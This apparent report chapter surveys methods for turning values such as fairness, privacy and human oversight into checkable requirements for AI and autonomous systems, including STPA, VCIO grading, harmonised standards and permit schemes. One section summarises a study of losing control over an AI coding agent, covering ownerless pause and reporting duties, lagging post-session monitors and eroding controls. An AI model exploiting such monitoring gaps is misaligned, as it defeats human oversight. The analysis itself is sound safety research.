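| Mask while the drone is filming the road | Leave the camera unmasked over the road | Somebody marked part of the road as private | The commander resolves any overlap before approving the flight |
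| Mask begins after homes come into view | Start the mask five seconds earlier | The software waits for a busy operator to confirm | The unit changes its procedure so that masking needs no confirmation |
| Mask ends while homes are still in view | Keep the mask on until the last home is out of view | The operator overrides it to follow a vehicle | The operator records a reason, and a privacy officer reviews it within a day |

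The same four questions apply to the supervising authority, which can suspend the drone's flights. It might let them continue after repeated breaches, suspend them during a flood when people need the drone, act months late because the commander reported a breach late, or lift the suspension before anyone has checked the repair. Inverting the third fault gives the authority a deadline, such as deciding within a week of a serious breach. The authority can meet that deadline only if the commander reports the breach at once, so immediate reporting becomes a requirement for the commander.

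In the earlier Glass Box study, a military drone could meet every norm while filming courtyards, because no norm covered privacy. STPA makes this omission less likely because analysts identify losses before anyone writes a norm. However, the handbook's examples of stakeholders are users, producers, customers and operators. The villagers are none of these, so an analyst still has to think of them.

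The best evidence for STPA concerns physical safety. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison of STPA with HAZOP at a fertiliser plant. HAZOP is an established method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw in the control of a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team with less than half the people and time, and no knowledge of the fire, identified its causes. Leveson, who developed STPA, calls this the most scientific comparison with HAZOP and admits that there are very few others. The comparison did not test how well STPA protects privacy or fairness.

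### Applications to AI

Researchers have begun to use STPA for AI. *E-LENS* (2025), a method for checking the ethics of AI systems, counts a loss of fairness or reputation as a loss, just as it does a loss of assets. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends the point of the ferry example to AI models, which may operate exactly as their developers trained them and still create a hazard. A study that MIT lists among its STPA work examined software that advises doctors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The study traced many failures to how people govern and maintain the technology, and recommended new oversight roles and more active monitoring.

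*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed application. It studies a hypothetical but typical developer of advanced AI whose own engineers use an AI agent to write code. It defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The study combines STPA with two related methods, one for finding gaps in published plans and one for studying how normal work drifts.

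The published plans described many technical controls but often did not name who was responsible for them. Four control actions had no named owner: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting the system, and reporting incidents. The plans also named someone who could expand the agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. Companies may have assigned owners internally, so these are gaps in what outsiders can verify.

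STPA also identified delay as a problem. For example, the safety team may order an agent to shut down too late to prevent harm because the team decides slowly or the warning is waiting in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends. A warning may therefore arrive after a colleague has approved the code.

The third method showed how working controls could weaken together. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, reviewers get more code to check, and staff remove alarms that have never detected a problem. Each change is reasonable by itself, but each reduces the margin of safety. An upgrade can also change the agent's behaviour suddenly while its monitors remain tuned to the old model.

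These findings come from public documents, and other analysts might have drawn the structure differently. The researchers used language models to suggest some scenarios. They did not estimate how likely or severe any problem was. They recommend that developers check each one against internal records. They drew the system's boundary around the company, so the study does not show whether the method works all the way up to the legislature.

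### The Social Responsibility Stack

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, applies control engineering directly to social values such as fairness and autonomy. Otman Basir, an engineer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposes six layers:

1. **Value grounding** turns values into indicators and constraints.
2. **Impact modelling** looks for vulnerable groups and for harmful feedback between the system and its users.
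3. **Design-time safeguards** build the constraints into the model, its data and its interface, for example by sending uncertain cases to a human.
4. **Behavioural feedback interfaces** show users how certain the system is and detect when they rely on it too much.
5. **Continuous social auditing** monitors the system in use and triggers corrections.
6. **Governance and stakeholder inclusion** gives a board, advised by a council of affected people, the authority to set limits, order changes or withdraw a version.

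Basir illustrates the first layer with fairness in hospital triage, where software helps decide which emergency patients to treat first. The translation has three steps. First, designers break fairness down into equal access to diagnosis, similar error rates across groups, and no disproportionate harm to high-risk groups. Second, they choose indicators for each part, such as the false-negative rate (FNR), which here is the share of urgent patients whom the software wrongly rates as not urgent. Third, they set a limit and attach it to the system. For any two groups A and B, the difference in this rate must not exceed ε:

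|FNR(A) − FNR(B)| ≤ ε

For example, if the software misses 4 of 100 urgent patients in group A and 9 of 100 in group B, the gap is 5 percentage points, which violates a limit of 3 points. The designers also decide what a violation triggers, such as a warning to doctors or a return to the previous version.

After deployment, Basir describes governance with three equations. In slightly simplified notation:

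x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t)

u(t) = π(y(0), …, y(t); κ)

Here x is the true state of the hospital's whole system, including the software, the doctors' habits and work pressure. In the first equation, the next state depends on the present one, on interventions (u) and on disturbances (w), such as a change in the patient population. In the second, auditors see only measurements (y), which contain errors (v). In the third, a policy (π) determines the intervention from the measurements so far, within limits and rules (κ) that the governance board has set.

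The system should stay within a safe region that four measurements define. Basir's sample scorecard gives a limit for each:

| Measurement | What it tracks | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness drift | Change in the system's predictions for each group since a baseline | At most 0.05 |
| Autonomy | Share of decisions with meaningful human review | At least 0.80 |
| Explanation clarity | How well users understand the explanations | At least 4 out of 5 |
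| Cognitive burden | Mental load on users | No higher than the baseline |

If 250 of 1,000 triage decisions had no meaningful human review, autonomy would be 0.75, which is below the limit. The response should be the smallest intervention that returns the system to the safe region. Fast interventions, such as sending more cases to doctors, can happen at once, but slower ones, such as retraining the model, need the board's approval.

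The stack is a design proposal that nobody has yet shown to work in a hospital. The paper applies the layers to triage, cooperating self-driving cars and government benefits, but only as illustrations without data, and the scorecard's results column is empty. Basir leaves a working implementation and trials to future work and does not claim that the equations guarantee safe behaviour.

### Feedback and delay

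A top-down translation is complete once every value has a requirement. In the control view, every order also needs a report, a recipient who can act on that report, and a deadline for its arrival. The nine-block grid assigns duties to layers and phases, but a control structure also makes these reporting channels and their delays explicit.

Delays can matter more than the quality of the rule. Suppose a hospital triages 200 patients a day. Auditors calculate the error gap over 30 days and take another 10 days to report it. The board meets every 90 days. A fault that begins on the first day could last 130 days and affect the triage of 26,000 patients, even if everyone does their job.

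Leveson observes that organisations commonly deal with delays by delegating control to lower levels, which get information sooner. Basir's fast interventions do this within limits the board sets. But these interventions respond only to what they can detect. If the software is confidently wrong about one group of patients, a safeguard that sends uncertain cases to a doctor will not catch the error.

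Basir's equations also treat delay too lightly, because he includes it in the measurement error v. A late report is a different problem from an inaccurate one, since it may describe last month's hospital perfectly. If reports take d days, the second equation should be:

y(t) = h(x(t−d)) + v(t)

The board would then have to estimate what has changed since the report before choosing an intervention.

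### Whether a value can be a measured variable

Basir's approach assumes that people can measure a social value and set a limit for it. Leveson notes that even in aviation, a controller has only measured values, which may be late or inaccurate. A better instrument can measure an aircraft's true altitude more closely, but there is no agreed quantity to measure for fairness. People who define it differently cannot settle their disagreement with better data.

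Basir's own measurements illustrate the difficulty. Fairness drift compares the system with its own past, so software that starts unfair and stays equally unfair has zero drift, while retraining that makes it fairer increases the drift. The auditors also monitor error rates by group, which could reveal the original unfairness, but the formal safe region includes only the drift. Even the limit on the error gap could be met by a hospital that misses 9 urgent patients in each group. Rewarding accuracy in training discourages this, but the fairness constraint does not forbid it.

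The paper gives two formulas for autonomy. One counts decisions made without meaningful human review, and the other counts actions that users had no choice about or could not undo. A hospital where doctors review every case but cannot reverse a decision would do well on the first and badly on the second, and neither formula measures whether patients had a say.

Basir replies that the measurements should be checked against people's experience through interviews, user studies and community consultations, which may lead the board to reinterpret a metric or change a limit. He also argues that explicit limits make conflicts between values visible, so that people can negotiate them. He warns that without trained auditors, appeal procedures and capable regulators, the system could decline into "symbolic compliance".

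Leveson could reply more strongly that STPA does not require a value to be a number. A loss is anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable, and controls can include law, culture and insurance. Leveson and Thomas also recommend monitoring the assumptions behind a safeguard. The drone's unit does not need a privacy score to check whether its map still shows every house. If an assumption fails, the unit has reason to act before anyone has measured a loss of privacy, but this works only for assumptions that somebody wrote down.

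Basir's reply is weaker because his design rules favour measurement. A system can pass design approval only if every value has at least one metric, a limit and a safeguard, so a team that cannot measure dignity must drop it or measure a poor substitute. After deployment, a measurement outside its limit automatically triggers a response, while an interview may or may not lead to one. A hospital could reduce this imbalance by letting its patient council trigger a review as readily as a breached limit does.

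## Relying on shared standards, indicators and permits

A hospital that sets its own limit for an error gap can tell whether its triage software stays within it. If another hospital sets a different limit or measures something else, patients and regulators cannot compare the two. Standards bodies therefore try to translate values once, in public, so that everyone can use the same measures and limits. In slides for a summer school, Hallensleben (2023) defines standardisation as building consensus among all relevant stakeholders and then expressing it in a concrete, practically useful form.

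Sebastian Hallensleben works at VDE, the German association for electrical engineering and information technology. He contrasts standards that would set explicit moral rules, such as a rule that a child matters more than an old person, with standards that would describe each system in a uniform way, such as "Privacy A, Transparency D, Fairness B". The second kind leaves buyers and regulators to decide what they will accept, and his work at VDE takes this approach.

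### From a value to a grade

The letters come from the VCIO model, short for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The AI Ethics Impact Group set out the model in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group, which included computer scientists, philosophers, engineers and social scientists.

In the VCIO model, a criterion defines what fulfils or violates a value. An indicator is a question that helps an assessor find out whether a system meets the criterion. The observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. The assessor still needs records or tests to choose the right one.

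Like van de Poel, the group holds that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, so people have to argue for each step. In its example, people who drink from a lake and people who fish in it can both use the phosphate level as an indicator of water quality but disagree about which level is better, because the drinkers want less phosphate than is good for the fish.

VDE developed the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) covers five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. The three criteria for accountability concern record-keeping during the system's life, channels for feedback and review, and responsible human oversight. One indicator under human oversight is whether a person can understand the system's current state and take over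 quickly. The table gives the possible grades for this indicator, which does not use E and F.

| Grade | Handover to a human operator |
|---|---|
| A | Always possible without a break; developers have tested it across the full range of operation and documented it |
| B | Always possible; developers have tested and documented it in the main modes of operation |
| C | Always possible; developers have tested it only now and then |
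| D | Always possible by design, but nobody has tested it |
| G | Developers have neither designed nor tested the system for a handover |

An inspector can decide which of these grades applies by reading the test records, without opening the software. A company can also use the table to plan its tests, for example by aiming for a B. The maker of a component can establish its grades once, and a company that builds the component into a product can reuse them without checking again.

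However, assessors skip the handover indicator unless the system has a "human in the loop", meaning that a person can intervene in every decision cycle. They would therefore skip it for a search drone without a radio link, without lowering the drone's grade. The specification has other questions for systems that people only monitor, but none of them covers taking over. As a result, assessors can end up asking fewer questions about intervention when a system gives people less power to intervene.

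### How a missing safeguard can earn a B

To combine grades, Hauschke and Hildebrandt convert the letters A to G into the numbers 0 to 6. The grade for a criterion is the average of its indicators, rounded to a whole number, and the grade for a value is the rounded average of its criteria.

Suppose the fire service's drone lets an officer approve or change every decision about the route. Its record-keeping and feedback channels both earn an A. Its interface and its record of the officer's decisions also earn an A, but the developers never designed a way for the officer to take over quickly, which earns a G. Since only these last two indicators apply to human oversight here, the calculation is:

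human oversight = (0 + 6) / 2 = 3, which is a D

accountability = (0 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 1, which is a B

A buyer who saw the B on a label would not learn that the officer cannot take over in an emergency.

As a partial safeguard, the specification marks some indicators as "negative anchors", and a G on one of these gives the whole criterion a G. The handover indicator is not among them. Even if it were, the drone would get a C for accountability, because there are no anchors at the level of values and the G for human oversight would be averaged with the two As.

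Two years earlier, the AI Ethics Impact Group had recommended against averaging. It compared averaging to school marks, where a good test makes up for a bad one, and contrasted this with water quality ratings, where a bad phosphate level lowers the result however good the salt level is. The group considers every indicator necessary, so it preferred the second method. If a company checks its system for bias but does nothing about the bias it finds, the effect is the same as not checking. The group acknowledged that minimum requirements give companies little reason to exceed them, and suggested adding a plus sign to the grade for extra effort.

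Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) met the same problem when they adapted VCIO to a robot that explores places with a suspected radiological hazard. In one of their invented examples, the developers have only partly defined the measures that protect the robot against attack, which earns a D. They consider this unacceptable for such a robot, yet averaging gives it a B for well-being. In another example, the robot has a 95% chance of detecting most people but only a 50% chance of detecting people of colour. They argue that this failure should carry all the way up to the grade for justice, because people's lives may depend on being detected. For a face-swapping entertainment app that works less well for some skin tones, they accept that averaging might be reasonable, provided users can see the low grade for non-discrimination.

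Martin and colleagues conclude that assessors should adapt the thresholds, and the rule for combining grades, to each system and use. The grades then suit the context better but are harder to compare, since a B for the robot would no longer mean the same as a B for the app.

The original report handles this better by keeping the grades constant and varying the minimum that each use requires. It sorts uses of AI into five classes by how severe the harm could be and how much the affected people depend on the decision. Uses in the lowest class need no ethical assessment, and in the highest class nobody should use an algorithmic system at all. For the classes in between, a regulator can demand higher grades as the risk rises. This works only if the regulator also sets minimums for important indicators, because a rule that only required a rescue drone to get at least a B for accountability would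 allow the drone that nobody can take over.

Later projects have built on the specification. The IEEE Standards Association (2024), part of the international engineering body IEEE, announced a joint specification that combines VDE's work with its own certification scheme and a framework called Positive AI, as a step towards a trust label. IEEE is also developing P8000.1, a standard for scoring AI systems, and its working group approved a first draft in April 2026. The draft gives a system seven separate scores, for principles such as privacy, safety and human oversight, so a high privacy score cannot offset a low safety score in a single total. But assessors select criteria to suit regional norms, legal systems and cultural values, so two systems with the same privacy score may have met different criteria.

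### Standard procedures and legal duties

Some standards prescribe a procedure but not its result. IEEE 7000-2021 describes how an engineering team should handle ethical concerns while designing a system. The team first explores how people will use the system and whom it may affect. It then elicits values by asking about the system's consequences, its effects on people's character and the duties it involves. The team ranks these values, turns them into "ethical value requirements" and derives the system's requirements from those. It records these links so that each requirement can be traced. Two companies can follow this procedure and reach different requirements, so a buyer cannot tell from their compliance which product protects privacy better.

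The AI Ethics Impact Group weighed procedural standards against standards for the system itself. It considers procedures better suited to values that people dispute or that depend on context. But companies with large compliance departments can use procedures as a "fig leaf", and procedures tend to move sensitive decisions into internal committees that outsiders cannot observe. The group therefore included both kinds of requirement in VCIO. The handover indicator combines them by covering the system's design and the developers' testing.

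European law gives standards a further role. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article does not specify how quickly someone must be able to stop a particular machine or how the provider should test this.

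Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, can supply such details. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal duties it covers. This presumption is a counts-as rule with legal force. Providers may show compliance in another way, but they have to make the case themselves, so most have a strong incentive to follow the standard.

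A joint committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC is responsible for the AI standards. The Commission had asked for them by April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline. Partly because the standards were late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Unlike a company's private translation, a shared one thus makes everyone wait while experts negotiate it.

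United Nations vehicle regulators have developed a method for assessing automated driving that combines several kinds of evidence. Auditors examine how the manufacturer manages safety and why it believes the vehicle is safe. Testers put the vehicle through dangerous situations on a track and observe it in ordinary traffic. After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles in service and reports safety problems to the authorities.

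Testing, audits and monitoring in service make up for one another's weaknesses. Testers can make a dummy child step out from between parked cars a hundred times, but they can test only situations that somebody has thought of. An audit can establish whether the manufacturer systematically looks for other situations. Monitoring can reveal those that everyone missed, but only once the vehicle is on the road.

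### Permits for one robot, one task and one place

A good grade does not give anyone permission to use a product in a particular place. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Regulations are rules that a recognised authority makes for safe design and operation. Standards are documents, usually written by a panel of experts, that explain how to prove compliance. Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies.

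Fisher and colleagues surveyed the field and found that most standards contained little about autonomy or about uncertain conditions, in which autonomy is both most useful and most dangerous. They also pointed out that certifiers sometimes need to know why a machine acted as it did. A car that speeds because it has stored the wrong speed limit has a fault, but one that speeds briefly to avoid a crash may not, and an inspector cannot tell them apart from their speed alone.

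In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) address permission as well as certification. They argue that the robotics industry confuses what a robot can do with what it may do. For example, a robot that can hand out medicine does not automatically have permission to do so in a care home. Their company, Wybe Labs, proposes a three-stage scheme called Autonomous Robotics Compliance.

| Stage | What people check | Who decides |
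|---|---|---|
| Model validation | Whether the AI model respects physical safety limits in a benchmark | An AI laboratory or benchmark consortium |
| System certification | Whether the complete robot reaches the thresholds for a field such as healthcare | An independent accredited body |
| Site authorisation | Whether one robot may do one class of task at one site | The site's operator and a named responsible person |

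Eide and Holt illustrate the stages with a robot that delivers meals in a care home. Its AI model passes the first stage only if it violates safety constraints in fewer than 15% of the relevant benchmark scenarios. They add the two later stages partly because, in tests by Google DeepMind, no leading model, including GPT-5, had a violation rate below 30%. That figure is out of date, since the models were from 2025. There is a case for the later stages even if newer models do better, because a model benchmark does not cover faulty sensors, imprecise motors or a ten-hour shift.

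In the second stage, the certifying body scores the complete robot on eight dimensions. In the example, the robot gets 920 for respecting safety limits and refusing tasks beyond its authority, but only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, where the minimum is 750. Its weighted average of 857 would pass comfortably under an averaging rule, but under ARC it gets only a conditional result because each dimension counts separately. Counting dimensions separately improves on the VDE specification's method, but in healthcare the scheme itself sets compulsory minimums for only two of the eight. The minimum of 750 is an extra one that a certifying body could choose to add.

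The third stage produces a permit for this robot, this class of task and this care home. The permit specifies how independently the robot may work, how close its contact with people may be, what kind of site it may work in, and whether it may keep learning. Some combinations are not allowed. For instance, a robot that physically assists people always needs live supervision, and one that learns on site cannot have the higher levels of autonomy. Experience in a care home does not count towards a permit for a private house.

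The meal robot starts with a provisional permit under supervision. To work more independently, it needs at least 400 supervised hours at the site, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, a score of at least 98% for following the prescribed steps when something goes wrong, and no unresolved serious incident. A near miss automatically suspends a permit and an injury that needs treatment revokes it, so people do not have to agree on new rules before a bad result changes what the robot may do.

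The threshold for interventions is less strict than it looks. Over 400 hours it allows one intervention. If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, a robot that needs them twice as often as the limit allows would average two in that time:

P(0 or 1 intervention) = e⁻² × (1 + 2) ≈ 0.41

Such a robot would therefore meet this condition about two times in five. A longer trial would separate good robots from bad ones more reliably. The count also gives a care home that wants the better permit a reason to discourage its staff from stepping in when they are unsure. Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as informed but unvalidated proposals, and hope that a Nordic research programme on robots in elder care will provide data.

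A more basic weakness is that the care home helps to authorise a robot it expects to benefit from. Bovens would ask which forum can question the care home about that decision. Eide and Holt mention oversight of the operator but do not say who may issue, suspend and audit the scheme's credentials. No authority has adopted ARC. Eide and Holt also note that a robot is not high-risk under the AI Act merely because it operates near people or in healthcare, so some care robots may not be subject to any of the Act's oversight duties.

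### Permission to use an autonomous weapon

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) similarly shifts approval from the machine to its use. Brennan Deveraux wrote the monograph for the US Army War College, but it gives his own views, not official policy. The US Department of War has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012. It regulates how the department develops and approves them and requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Deveraux counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate" in the short directive and complains that commanders still cannot tell what they must do before launching such a weapon.

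He proposes rules of four kinds:

- **Certification** applies to people. Operators would earn a formal qualification by studying the weapon and completing simulated missions.
- **Authority** depends on the weapon. A division commander might have to approve one that operates deep in enemy territory, while a battalion commander could approve a less controversial one.
- **Restrictions** limit the mission. The department could forbid attacks on people or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, and commanders' staff would complete a checklist for everything else.
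- **Accountability** follows an unintended attack. The unit would have to investigate, and the findings would go into a database like the one for aviation accidents.

The checklist is the most useful part for people writing requirements. It covers the weapon's flight path, the area where it may attack, how long it may operate without human contact, which targets it may attack in each phase, and the tactical reason for using it. An investigator can compare most of these entries with the flight record. The entries would fit the operators' advance measures in Verdiesen's grid, where the Dutch armed forces rely on more general rules of engagement.

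Deveraux's history of such weapons supports limits on area and time. In the 1980s, the US Navy had a missile that could search for enemy ships beyond the horizon, but never fired it at an enemy. The Air Force and Army later developed a small weapon that could hunt for vehicles. It passed its tests, but Deveraux quotes a former deputy defence secretary as saying that leaders did not field it because the risk of unintended attacks grew with the search area and the length of the mission.

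Deveraux's account of human judgement is less convincing. He wants policy to affirm that a lawful attack planned by trained and certified staff satisfies the requirement for appropriate human judgement. He would also redefine the "loop" to include the weapon's design and planning, so that no weapon could count as outside human control. He is right that people make important decisions long before launch, and that armies accept this for artillery. But if every weapon is under human control by definition, the term no longer distinguishes careful planning from careless planning. Policy would have to rely on the checklist to make that distinction, and staff can fill in a checklist without thinking, just as an officer can sign forty routes without thinking.

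### Who writes the yardstick

One public standard is easier to scrutinise than a hundred companies' private thresholds. A patients' group that objects to an indicator can focus its criticism on one document. Both corrections and mistakes in that document affect every product, so it matters who helps write it.

The VDE specification falls short of Hallensleben's ideal of consensus among all relevant stakeholders. According to its preface, the procedure does not require all potential stakeholders to take part, and VDE published no draft. The preface lists 17 experts besides the initiators and VDE's staff. Nine worked for BASF, Siemens or SAP and four for universities. It lists none of the 17 as representing a consumer organisation, a trade union or a patients' group. Yet a developer can earn an A for its definition of fairness under this specification only by drawing it up with the people the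 system affects, including marginalised groups.

Hallensleben led the VDE project, and by July 2023 he also chaired the CEN and CENELEC committee that was writing standards for the AI Act. This overlap means that choices made in a small group, without a public draft, can end up in documents with legal force. The overlap is not evidence of improper influence, since few people know the subject well and a new committee needs them. Companies that send several experts are likely to have more say over what earns an A than people who can't afford to send one.

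Wybe Labs wrote both the certification scheme and the permit scheme that depends on it, though it published the draft permit scheme and invited comments until 30 November 2026. Opening a draft to comment helps only those who have the time and knowledge to respond. Standards bodies could pay for affected groups to take part, and could publish the objections they reject. They could also require a label to show the grade for each indicator, so that a fire service comparing two drones would see the G for the missing handover, whatever weight the experts had given it.

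## Before deployment: whether a value survives its translation

Every approach described so far relies on requirements that match the value people derived them from. A committee can publish a fairness limit for triage software, and a hospital can monitor compliance, enforce the limit and earn a certificate for meeting it. But if the limit does not capture what makes triage fair, the software can meet it and still triage patients unfairly.

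### The case against translation

The best-known objection comes from *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* by Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), which criticises attempts to build fair machine-learning software. Computer scientists usually work by abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness and justice are properties of social settings, such as a court or a workplace, so anyone who calls an algorithm fair without considering its setting is mistaken about what kind of thing can be fair. They describe five traps that follow from this error. The table illustrates each with an invented mistake by the fire service.

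| Trap | The mistake | Example with the search drone |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system in which the value matters | The team tests the camera but ignores who watches the footage |
| Portability | Reusing a solution in a setting it does not suit | The crew keeps a flying height that was safe over forest when it moves to a housing estate |
| Formalism | Taking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a value | The team defines privacy as at most two minutes of footage per garden |
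| Ripple effect | Ignoring how technology changes the people around it | Officers stop searching on foot because the drone usually finds people |
| Solutionism | Assuming that technology is the best answer | The service buys a drone when it needed more night staff |

The frameworks at least partly address most of these traps. The three layers guard against the framing trap, and counts-as rules that name their context guard against the portability trap. A team can also cancel a project, and reviews after deployment can reveal ripple effects. The formalism trap is harder to avoid, because every translation method ends with a condition that somebody can check.

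Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach made this last problem more precise in 2021, using ideas about measurement from the social sciences. Nobody can observe fairness, risk or need directly, so people infer them from things they can observe. The resulting measure is unreliable if it gives different results for the same case, and invalid if it measures something other than the concept it stands for.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a seriously invalid measure in software that selected American patients for extra care. The software used the cost of patients' past treatment to measure how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated black patients' needs. It predicted costs well, so a test of those predictions would not have exposed the fault.

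Even the groups in a fairness test depend on a choice of measure. The teaching text *Science and Technology Studies* notes that "race" may refer to how people identify themselves, how others see them, what they look like, or how they think others see them. An auditor who compares error rates by race could reach different conclusions depending on which of these is measured. The text recommends collecting several measures, which helps an auditor notice a bad one, but people still have to decide what to do when the measures disagree.

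### How transparency became narrower

Some sceptics argue that the same thing has happened to transparency in European law. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2023) complain that scholars and regulators often treat transparency in AI as a matter of explaining an algorithm's outputs. In Moats's summary of their argument in *The Narrowing of Values*, transparency used to mean that companies opened their records and accounts to watchdogs. Explaining one decision is a poor substitute, because a bank could explain why its software refused a loan and still conceal who chose the software, what tests it failed and how many customers complained. Busuioc and colleagues also argue that the AI Act reinforces secrecy, and they want disclosure restored as a necessary but insufficient condition of accountability.

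The charge goes too far as a description of the whole AI Act. The article appeared before the EU adopted the final text in 2024, and *High-risk AI transparency?* finds that the Act grants oversight bodies broad powers to obtain information. Söderlund, in a doctoral thesis on EU law, likewise examines transparency separately for individuals and for oversight bodies. An authority may therefore see much that the public does not, and whether this counts as transparency depends on who is meant to have access to the information.

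Moats and Sonja Trifuljesko spent a long period with a Finnish start-up that wanted to put ethical principles into practice for the cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam. The start-up began with several principles and chose transparency because it seemed to make the others possible. It then consulted developers, city governments and members of the public, and built a public register in which developers disclose the risks of their systems and how they handle fairness and privacy. By the end, the meaning of transparency had narrowed to developers reporting on themselves.

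Nobody intended this, but the start-up could not force companies to reveal more and needed a version that all the participants would accept. The register is still useful, since citizens can read about systems they might not otherwise have known existed. But it provides only part of what people originally meant by transparency, and a later reader who sees only the register may not notice what is missing.

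### Two fair requirements that exclude each other

A value can also be impossible to translate in full because two reasonable requirements derived from it are incompatible. Suppose a hospital wants its triage software to be fair to older and younger patients. A doctor proposes that an "urgent" rating should be equally likely to be correct in both groups. A patients' representative proposes that non-urgent patients in both groups should be equally likely to be wrongly rated urgent and given needless tests.

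Whether the hospital can meet both depends on four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of patients who really are urgent.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of patients rated urgent who really are urgent.
- **FNR**, the false-negative rate, is the share of urgent patients whom the software misses.
- **FPR**, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-urgent patients whom the software wrongly rates as urgent.

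The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used the following relation between them in a 2017 paper on software that predicts reoffending:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting patients. In a group of N, the software correctly identifies p × (1 − FNR) × N urgent patients. For each of these there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the number of non-urgent patients, (1 − p) × N, gives the false-positive rate.

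Suppose the software has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, but half of the older patients are urgent and only a fifth of the younger ones:

older patients: FPR = 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

younger patients: FPR = 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

The table shows the same result for 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 500 | 200 |
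| Urgent and rated urgent | 400 | 160 |
| Not urgent but rated urgent | 100 | 40 |
| Share of "urgent" ratings that are correct | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Share of non-urgent patients with a false alarm | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The software meets the doctor's requirement exactly, yet older patients who are not urgent are four times as likely to get a false alarm. The hospital could try to reduce their false-alarm rate to 5%. If it kept the PPV at 80%, the software would have to miss 400 of the 500 urgent older patients instead of 100. Keeping the number missed at 100 would require a much more accurate test for older patients. The PPV for that group would then rise to 94%, and an "urgent" rating would no longer mean the same for both groups.

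The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the software raises no false alarms. Otherwise, the hospital cannot equalise all three rates, even with better engineering. A tool that checks rules for contradictions would miss this conflict unless someone also gave it the base rates, because the two requirements are compatible when the base rates are equal.

Translating fairness is still worthwhile despite this result, but "be fair to both groups" leaves a choice that people have to make by considering who would be harmed. In triage, missing an urgent patient is usually worse than ordering a needless test, so the hospital might insist on equal false-negative rates and accept unequal false alarms. For software that selects people for a police search, false alarms might matter more. The base rate can also be wrong, because it is measured from records. If doctors have been slower to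 recognise emergencies in young people, the records will make young patients look less urgent than they are.

### What fourteen experts made of an autonomous weapon

Somebody has to decide which values matter before anyone can specify them. Verdiesen and Dignum used an expert panel for this step, which the earlier drone study had skipped. They invited 33 people who worked on autonomous weapons or related subjects, and 14 took part in one of two online sessions. They included soldiers, researchers, policymakers and people from industry and a non-governmental organisation. Two participants filled in part of the questionnaire at the wrong time, which left 12 usable results.

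In the scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. It detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. The participants ranked six options from most to least acceptable, chose the values relevant to each from a list of 16, discussed the values and ranked the options again. The table gives the combined rankings.

| Option | What the weapon does | Rank before | Rank after |
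|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identifies weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| B | Identifies the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| C | Identifies the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| D | Recognises three armed enemies by their faces with 99% confidence and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
| E | Recognises them in the same way and asks the commander for permission | 3 | 3 |
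| F | None of these options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The only change in the ranking was that options C and D swapped places. Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options, but the data are too weak to support this. The study had no comparison group that ranked the options twice without a discussion. If the scores for C and D were close, one or two people could have caused the swap. Most participants also said that they had not changed their order or had not meant to.

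The study is more informative about the list of values. Verdiesen and Dignum had drawn it up from earlier research and a pilot study, yet participants named about ten values that it lacked. Three were distinction, necessity and precaution, which are basic principles of the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and designers who derived their norms from the original list might have had no norm for this. The missing values also included accuracy, security and the mental health of the troops.

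People with different training reacted to the phrase "99% confidence" in opposite ways. An expert in computer vision considered 99% too uncertain and thought the figure made the system harder to understand. Military participants without that expertise took it as a sign of greater reliability. If the figure is accurate, about 10 in every 1,000 identifications made at that confidence level would be wrong, and whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an error. These participants would have approved or rejected a requirement for "at least 99% confidence" for different reasons, even though it would look precise.

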